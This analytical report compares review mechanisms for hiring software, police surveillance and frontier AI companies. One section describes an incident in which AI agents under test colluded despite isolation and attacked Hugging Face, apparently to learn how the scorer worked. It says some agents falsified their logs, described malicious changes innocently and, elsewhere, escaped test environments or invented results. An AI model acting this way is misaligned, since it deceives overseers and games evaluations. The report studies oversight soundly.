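The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It also reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

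According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. All the companies on those lists had at least published something, so the review left out companies that might have been ignoring the law altogether.

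The department mostly waits for complaints, and in September 2024 it said it had received none. That is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. When the state's auditors posed as people with complaints, one was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did.

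In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether audits are up to date and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The second refusal matters more, because an employer that publishes nothing will still attract little attention.

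In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins, named the Comptroller's audit as one of three notable developments in the regulation of AI in employment. Another was an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use it. New York City, by contrast, mainly requires employers to measure and publish outcomes.

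### The case for the law

Before the law, no jurisdiction required employers to publish figures like these. By late 2024, researchers could compare 116 audits by 11 organisations, and they could criticise the random test data and missing applicants because the reports were public. The law also created paid work for auditors and let them try out methods.

Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law's most useful effect may be inside companies. To commission an audit, an employer has to find out what its software does, record the results and consider whether it needs the software at all. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

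It is unknown whether this helped the city's applicants. A company that gives up its software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software or less. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human decisions, so applicants can't use an audit to compare the software with human recruiters.

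## Police surveillance technology in Oakland: a commission's yearly review

Oakland, California, has a standing body that reviews the surveillance technology its own departments use, whereas New York City has none for the hiring software that employers use. Every year, Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews a report on each approved technology, and the elected city council then decides whether the city may keep using it. The council set up this system through its *Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018), under which the reports are meant to let the council and the public verify that departments respect civil rights safeguards.

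### Who advises and who decides

The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large member and one for the mayor. The mayor appoints the members and the council approves them. DeVries (2015) proposed this appointment process in *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* while working for the city administrator.

The ordinance covers devices and software that collect, analyse or share information someone could link to a person or group. Examples include licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras and software that monitors social media. The ordinance excludes ordinary office equipment and the police's case management systems. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) extended an existing ban on face recognition to other biometric surveillance and to *predictive policing*, software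 that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved.

Before a department uses a new technology, it must write an impact report and a *use policy*, which sets out who may use the technology and for what purposes, how long the city keeps the data, and who else can see it. The commission then recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. The council may approve the technology only if it concludes that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties will be safe, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.

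The yearly review starts with a report that the department must submit each spring. The commission can recommend that the city keep using the technology, that it stop, or that the council change the policy. The council must reconsider its original judgement about costs and benefits. If it reverses that judgement, the city must stop using the technology.

This is close to a one-year term, but approval doesn't lapse if a report is late or the council never votes. The commission can extend a report's deadline once, by up to 60 days, and the ordinance gives it no penalty to impose after that. If the commission takes more than 90 days to review a report, the department can go to the council without the commission's advice. The ordinance's one automatic stop doesn't apply to yearly reviews, only to technology the city already had and was submitting for approval. If the commission missed its 90-day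 limit and the council didn't approve the technology within four meetings, the city had to stop using it until the council did.

Anyone can ask a court to order the city to follow the ordinance or a use policy. A person whose data the city has collected or shared unlawfully can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

### What the police put in their reports

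CrimeTracer is a search engine for police records that many agencies share. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for November 2025 includes the Oakland police's report on CrimeTracer for 2024. The table compares most of what the ordinance requires with what the police provided.

| Required information | What the police reported for 2024 |
|---|---|
| How the department used the technology | 204,750 searches from 423 user accounts |
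| Data sharing with outside bodies | The agencies and regions with access, including six federal agencies, but no figures on who viewed the data |
| Complaints | None |
| Race of the people affected | Not provided, because staff would have to check tens of thousands of searches |
| Audits and violations | No internal audit and no known investigation of misuse |
| Data breaches | None known |
| Effectiveness | Five investigations in which a search helped |
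| Public records requests | None |
| Proposed changes to the policy | None |

A department must also report its costs and, if relevant, the places where it used the technology. The commission can waive the figures on race if it finds that collecting them would be too burdensome or intrusive relative to what they would reveal. The police asked for this waiver.

The report has an entry under nearly every heading but gives the commission little to judge. The police could have audited individual searches for misuse but didn't, so the absence of known misuse is weak evidence that none occurred. The ordinance requires departments to report the results of any internal audits, but it doesn't require an audit every year. The five successful investigations may well have mattered a great deal to the victims, but the commission can't learn anything about the other searches from them.

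The report on ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, has more substance. According to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for February, the system sent police 6,280 alerts in 2024. Nobody had called to report shots fired in 97 percent of those cases. The alerts led police to 125 shootings in which someone was hit, and officers recovered 50 guns. The police and the company also checked that every login belonged to an authorised user. The city paid about $1.05 million for 15 months of the service.

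Only 20 percent of the alerts resulted in a crime report. The others may have been false alarms or real shots that left no evidence. A commissioner weighing benefits against costs would need to know which was more common, but the police gave no error rate. The police looked for complaints by asking council members' offices, which would miss residents who hadn't contacted their council member. Neither report includes a survey of officers, who could say how often an alert sends them to an empty street.

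Both reports were also late. The CrimeTracer report is dated May 2025 but wasn't on the agenda until November. The ShotSpotter report is dated August 2025 but wasn't on the agenda until February 2026, 13 months after the end of the year it covered. An extension would have expired by the end of June 2025. Reporting was more timely the following year. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June lists several reports on 2025, including one on livestream transmitters that the police hadn't used at all that year. A strict schedule puts even unused technology on the same agenda as the plate readers.

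Most reviews cause little conflict. At one meeting in 2025, the commission unanimously approved all but one report in a batch, according to its minutes (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). When the commission, the police and the council all agree, nobody can tell whether the commission's advice made any difference. The Flock cameras are a better test because the commission and the council disagreed about them.

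### The vote on the Flock cameras

A licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles and converts their plates into text. Police can then search for a vehicle's past locations or receive an alert when a wanted car passes. Flock Safety, a private company, supplies about 300 of these cameras in Oakland.

In April 2024, *Governor Newsom Announces Contract to Install 480 New High-Tech Cameras* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) reported that the California Highway Patrol had hired Flock to install cameras in Oakland and on nearby freeways. Brian Hofer, who later chaired the commission's debates on the police's 2024 reports, pointed out in The Oaklandside's *CHP to control Oakland’s 300-camera vehicle surveillance network* (2024) that Oakland's ordinance doesn't apply to the Highway Patrol, which has no duty to report to the city. The Oakland police still report on their own use of plate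 readers.

In 2025, the police proposed their own two-year contract with Flock. The City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement* used a single resolution for a new use policy, a contract worth up to $2,252,500 for plate readers and movable cameras, and a waiver of competitive bidding. Three bodies voted on the plan.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Privacy Advisory Commission | 4–2 against the new policy |
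| 18 November 2025 | The council's Public Safety Committee | 2–2, so the contract didn't advance |
| 16 December 2025 | City council | 7–1 in favour |

The commission's majority worried about who would get the data and whether the city could trust Flock to protect it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Hofer and another member, Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterward over what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. Hofer then sued the city. He alleged that the police had broken their own rules against sharing Flock data with agencies outside California, according to Oakland North.

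More than 100 people signed up to speak at the committee meeting, most of them against the contract, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). Many feared that federal agents would use the cameras to find immigrants. In a letter published by the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, a coalition claimed that seven federal agencies had accessed Oakland's data despite a state law. The coalition also cited a study of Oak Park in which 99 percent of alerts led to no police action.

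Supporters, including many business owners, argued that the cameras would reduce crime. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, among the supporters, though Flock has an interest in presenting its support as broad. KTVU's *Debate grows over Flock license plate cameras in Alameda County* reports that the company later said it had disabled its national search feature for all California agencies in 2025.

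Only Carroll Fife voted against the plan in the full council, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Charlene Wang and Ken Houston, who had backed it in committee, voted for it again.

### Influence on the terms

The council rejected the commission's advice but seems to have responded to its concerns. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, an aggregator's summary, lists several amendments. They prohibit sharing data with immigration authorities or for other states' investigations of reproductive or gender-related care. They also require two approvals for any new data sharing, an independent audit every quarter, and a search for other suppliers within 18 months. Kurrant's *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras* confirms the search for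 other suppliers.

If the summary is accurate, the audits would fill the largest gap in reports like the one on CrimeTracer. The committee's deadlock, the lawsuit and the crowd at the November meeting also pushed the council in this direction, so the commission doesn't deserve all the credit. The commission's clearest contribution was to put specific objections on the record two months before the final vote, and the council had to consider them.

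In its 4–2 vote, the commission opposed a new policy that the police needed before they could connect private cameras to their system, as Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded* explains. It did not recommend switching off the existing cameras. The council's resolution combined the expansion with a contract for the plate readers, so a council member who wanted to keep the readers but not add private cameras would have needed an amendment. Separate votes would have shown more clearly which part of the commission's advice the council rejected.

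### The contract that nobody signed

The council's vote authorised city officials to sign the contract, but by August 2026 they hadn't. In *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026), a local journalist who writes as the Oakland Observer said the police had confirmed this to him. The city therefore still lacked the movable cameras and the connection to private cameras, which the police had told the council were essential. *Flock cameras roll even though Oakland has yet to sign contract* (Urbach) reported that the contract was still unsigned in November and that officials weren't explaining why.

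The existing cameras kept running, probably under the city's agreement with the Highway Patrol. They captured about 638 million plates in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day. The city does not have the expansion that the council approved, and any safeguard that the council demanded in return but wrote only into the new contract does not yet bind Flock.

One theory is that the city is waiting for the outcome of litigation, but the Oakland Observer called this speculation. If the theory is correct, the litigation has delayed the expansion, which the commission's vote did not stop.

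The yearly review continued in June 2026, when the commission considered the police's report on plate readers for 2025 and a revised policy, according to draft minutes from the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026). Five members voted. The commission's formal powers don't appear to have changed in 2026, but its membership did. In July the mayor nominated two people who worked for the same company, one senior to the other. A resident objected in comments on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission* that this would narrow the range of views. The mayor and council choose the members, so they can change the advice they receive without changing the ordinance.

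### Los Angeles and San Diego

Los Angeles relied on an inspector general, who examined the police department's records and contracts and published a 98-page report in July 2026. Plate-reader alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles in two months of 2025, but the inspector general recommended against new cameras or contracts until the city consulted the public and reassessed its suppliers and data sharing. The civilian board that oversees the police approved the recommendations, according to KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026).

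The department's three-year contract with Flock had expired three days earlier, and the police had already stopped working with the company, so the report can't have been the only reason for the pause. But with the contract expired, the department needed a new agreement to resume, whereas Oakland's police could carry on without signing one.

In its yearly review in November 2026, San Diego's council voted unanimously to withdraw authorisation for Flock's plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw it for "smart streetlights". KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reported that the council let the police keep dozens of other technologies. Five months earlier, a majority of the council had voted to continue the Flock contract.

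Since then, news had emerged that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police denied any misuse and said the city's 500 cameras had helped to solve 941 cases since 2023. That figure doesn't show how many of those cases they would have solved anyway, or whether officers had used the cameras properly. Raul Campillo, a council member who had supported the readers, demanded their suspension and an audit of how the police had used them.

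The council president moved the review forward from December because of the news. The incident seems to have changed members' minds, and the yearly review already included a separate vote on each technology. KPBS doesn't attribute the reversal to advice from the city's own privacy board. San Diego is therefore good evidence that a regular vote can end a deployment, but little evidence that an advisory finding can.

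The cameras will stay on their poles until the city and Flock agree on how to remove them. They are attached to equipment covered by a separate streetlight contract with another company, Ubicquia.

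## Frontier AI companies today: published grades and an outside incident inquiry

San Diego's council votes every year on whether its police may keep a surveillance technology, but no public body regularly votes on whether OpenAI or Anthropic may keep running a frontier model. Nonprofits do much of the outside scrutiny of these companies, and they are limited to public documents or whatever access a company grants them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies, mostly using public documents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses OpenAI's internal logs but covers a single incident.

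### From public documents to a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published its first index in November 2024 and now aims for two a year. The fourth edition, from summer 2026, has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
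| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, response to serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks and responds to them |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling future systems, monitoring of internal use |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing a model's standing instructions, reporting incidents |

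The institute's staff gather the evidence, mainly from companies' research papers, policies and *system cards* (developers' descriptions of a model's tests and limits). They also use news reports, benchmark results and the work of other groups. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied much of the evidence for that domain.

In April 2026 the institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about matters companies rarely disclose. Nearly half concern whistleblowing policies, and the others cover outside testing, the internal use of new models, and safety teams. In this edition, the institute also asks about each outside evaluator's ties to the company, including whether the evaluator depends on the company for business.

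The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it to seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well. The grading scales are absolute, so a company can't earn an A just by beating its rivals. The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain.

The institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F, and takes two averages:

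domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores.

Every domain therefore has the same weight, whether it has four indicators or ten.

### The grades of summer 2026

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
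| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute appears to round scores down. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, yet Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though one passage of the index lists its grade as C+.

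A difference that small means very little. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain. If one of them had given OpenAI a C+ instead of a C in one domain, the domain score would have risen by 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Two such changes would have let OpenAI keep its old grade. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is more than a full letter grade, so it is much less likely to depend on a few close decisions.

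The method also changed between the two editions. The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two to Current Harms, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use. It added one reviewer to the panel.

These changes make it hard to explain why xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers gave it an F for Current Harms and criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children. A D in that domain would have been about enough to raise its overall grade to a D-. xAI's conduct may have worsened, or the new indicator may have given more weight to such conduct. xAI also didn't answer this survey, although it had answered earlier ones. Comparisons with the first edition are weaker still, because it covered only six companies.

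### A grade for the company, not the model

The index assesses company practices. A hospital deciding whether to renew a triage assistant could use it to check whether the developer of the underlying model has a published safety framework and allows outside testing, but not whether the assistant ranks elderly patients correctly. The benchmark scores cover the models themselves, but the institute describes them as a floor that leaves out many real harms.

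Some indicators have little to do with any deployment. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also says that it can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they seldom disclose this, and that its focus on documents may undervalue a good safety culture. A company with mediocre practices and thorough documents could therefore outscore one with better practices that publishes little.

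The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. Not answering may have lowered their grades, both directly and by leaving gaps in the evidence, but they also tend to publish less. Z.ai, which did answer, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud.

Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some thought there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. All three companies received an F. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators use a separate result for "insufficient evidence", which would distinguish a company with no protections from one that hasn't described them.

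### The reviewers and the institute's own positions

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages. If one reviewer gives a company an A and another gives it an F, the average is a C, the same as if both had given it a C. Readers can't tell which happened, though somebody should find out why the reviewers disagreed in the first case. Colorado's commissions at least publish the number of votes on each side.

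The comments suggest that reviewers didn't treat every company the same way. They explicitly took military work into account only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped their bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work too. Anthropic's involvement may have been better documented, or reviewers may have expected more of the company with the best record.

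The Future of Life Institute takes a strong position on the subject it grades. It organised the statement on superintelligence, and the index urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their earlier commitments to pause development. The institute also chose the indicators, gathered the evidence and picked all seven reviewers. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's website.

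People with strong views can still grade fairly, and these reviewers know the field well. The published domain scores also allow a partial check for bias. No company scored above a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain closest to the institute's campaigns. Leaving that domain out does not change the order of the top four companies. The institute's views are therefore more likely to have lowered the grades than to have affected which leading company comes first.

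It is hard to tell whether the grades have changed anything. Meta improved, and five companies published or updated safety frameworks, but approaching legal deadlines in the EU and the United States and Meta's new leadership could well explain these changes without the index. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, which the reviewers considered the most troubling change. Companies have no duty to respond to a grade, and xAI could stop answering the survey with no penalty beyond a worse score.

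### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing was completed only after a period of broad internal use, and the index recommended that it evaluate the risks before such use began. This warning became relevant in July 2026, about five weeks after the index's evidence cutoff, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Agents* are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI didn't know at the time what they were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

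OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A review that covered only public products would have missed it.

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work, spending six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August.

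OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Employees answered the researchers' questions and collected more data when asked. This was far better evidence than the index was based on. But the researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

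They concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI set the period and agreed to seven questions. According to METR, the period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The researchers were not to examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. They also could not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report, which they didn't see before it came out.

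Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told reporters that the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. The repairs would matter at least as much as the attack in deciding whether agents like these should keep running.

Soon after the attack became public, METR had proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them closely. It wanted those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data to find the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the OpenAI inquiry, the researchers couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too, according to a passage of METR's report that a reader quoted in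 the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The researchers could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but had little chance of finding out how training had led them to do it.

### How more time changed the findings

The first visit was supposed to be the only one. After two days, the researchers questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them broader data.

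The extra days allowed the researchers to correct mistakes. They had assumed that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Cotra told reporters that the researchers did not understand the complex way the agents organised themselves until the last day. A report written after two days would probably have got important points wrong, and readers could not have known.

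The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" because it tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the agent analysing the transcript failed to make the deception clear. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. METR found no specific evidence that the analysing agents had understated anything on purpose, but a model from another developer would have been a useful check.

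The operating record was also unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small passages in which an agent had succeeded in making its log differ from what it had done. Hospitals may record falls badly and police departments may skip their audits, but people keep those records. A reviewer of an AI agent needs at least one copy of the record that the agent can't alter.

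### Control over publication and money

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, but readers can't verify this.

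METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. It also admits that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR writes that these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

One commenter in the online discussion argued that such an inquiry is not independent, because OpenAI could cut off METR's access and free credits if it disliked the result. Another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both have a point. The report includes findings that reflect badly on OpenAI, including that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack and that some falsified their logs. But OpenAI probably had the most influence earlier, when it decided which questions the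 researchers could ask.

The inquiry didn't decide whether the main model would stay in use. According to the same discussion, OpenAI had announced that it had deactivated the model on 28 July, the day before the first visit. OpenAI used the findings in its own analysis and promised to improve its support for future investigations.

### Nine companies or one week

The index and the inquiry differ on most of the questions one would ask about a renewal review.

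| | AI Safety Index | METR's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed | Seven reviewers whom the institute chose | Three researchers whom OpenAI invited |
| Coverage | Nine companies | One company, mostly one week |
| Main evidence | Public documents and five survey replies | Internal logs and answers from employees |
| Publication | Average grades and selected comments | A 91-page report that OpenAI could redact |
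| Who could act on it | Anyone, but nobody had to | OpenAI |

The index supports the claim that Anthropic discloses more about its safety practices than Mistral, but it can't establish whether Anthropic's agents would attack another company during a test. METR's inquiry established that OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, but not whether they are more dangerous than other companies' agents.

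METR has also tried something in between. For its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or inventing results. Such a comparison could reveal much more than the index about how models behave in use. But it depends on companies volunteering, and a company has less reason to volunteer if it has a lot to hide.

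### The dismissals of October 2026

Neither the index nor the inquiry surveyed the people who work with the models. The institute sends its survey to the company, and it uses past incidents, leaders' behaviour and outside evidence to judge whether employees can report problems safely. METR did talk to employees, and its main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety.

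Two of them linked their dismissal to outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

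Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. According to the three researchers' letter, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

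Wang, however, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement on 9 October, the company said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers described in their letter (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It also told reporters that the researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and still planned to embed outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

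Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the three shared or which rules they broke. It says it generally keeps such matters private. An AI company has secrets worth protecting, and an employee could share too much with an evaluator in good faith. There is also some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism. On 11 September, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job about three weeks later. That doesn't establish a connection, but his colleagues could easily suspect one.

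### Why a staff survey depends on freedom to speak

The three researchers warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid. If so, the dismissals would damage a practitioner survey even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell whether their own conversation with an evaluator would be safe, so the cautious choice is to say nothing.

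Fear could keep a review body from learning about a problem. In an invented example, eight engineers know that an AI agent's logs leave out some of its actions, and the body surveys them all. If each has a 30 percent chance of mentioning the problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. If fear reduces each engineer's chance to 5 percent, the figure falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. If only two engineers know, the same fear lowers the chance from 51 percent to 10 percent. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently, but a well-publicised dismissal would affect all of them at once, so the true figures could be lower.

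Lawyers may hold back criticism in surveys of judges for a similar reason, but they don't work for the judge, and there may be hundreds of them. The people who understand a frontier model's failures mostly work for its developer, and only a few may know about any one failure. Confidentiality protects these employees less than it protects lawyers, because managers may be able to work out who knew about a failure.

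Published policies are weak evidence that staff can speak freely. The summer index found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers gave credit for features such as anonymous reporting, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They reached that view about OpenAI four months before the October dismissals.

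## New and proposed laws for repeated independent assessment of frontier developers

METR could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add an assessment of the very largest developers at least every six months. California and Connecticut have passed laws on who may assess AI companies or their systems, but neither state requires anyone to commission an assessment. None of these measures appears to set a date by which a frontier model's deployment must be renewed. Whatever the assessor finds, the model stays in use unless someone with the power to stop it does so.

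### What the states have passed

In October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues compared the American laws and bills on independent assessment. The table shows the main ones and lists the FRONTIER Act's two checks separately.

| Measure | Who undergoes assessment | How often | Who approves the assessors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | No agency named | Law since July 2026 |
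| California SB 813 | Volunteers | No schedule | Government Operations Agency | Law since September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Companies that hire an AI auditor | No schedule | Auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Law since September 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Volunteers | No schedule | Department of Consumer Protection | Law since May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large frontier developers | Yearly | No licence needed | Bill |
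| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large frontier developers | At least every six months | Department of Commerce | Bill |

The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risk, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The law names no agency to approve auditors, so it is unclear who will decide what counts as competent. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap, and some auditors there tested tools with random numbers.

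California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, an organisation can earn official status as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 sets standards for the independence, transparency and integrity of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. Neither law applies to a developer that hires no IVO or auditor, but a buyer or insurer could still insist on an IVO that the state has vetted.

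Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states as background that AI agents had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols.

Connecticut's law sets up a pilot in which the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. It is the only one of these laws that focuses on systems, so the supplier of the invented triage assistant could volunteer for the pilot. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This incentive will mostly attract companies that expect to pass, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about everyone else's systems. If the supplier later replaced the model, a court would also need to know which version the IVO had verified.

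Two other states have done less. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

### Two checks in the federal bill

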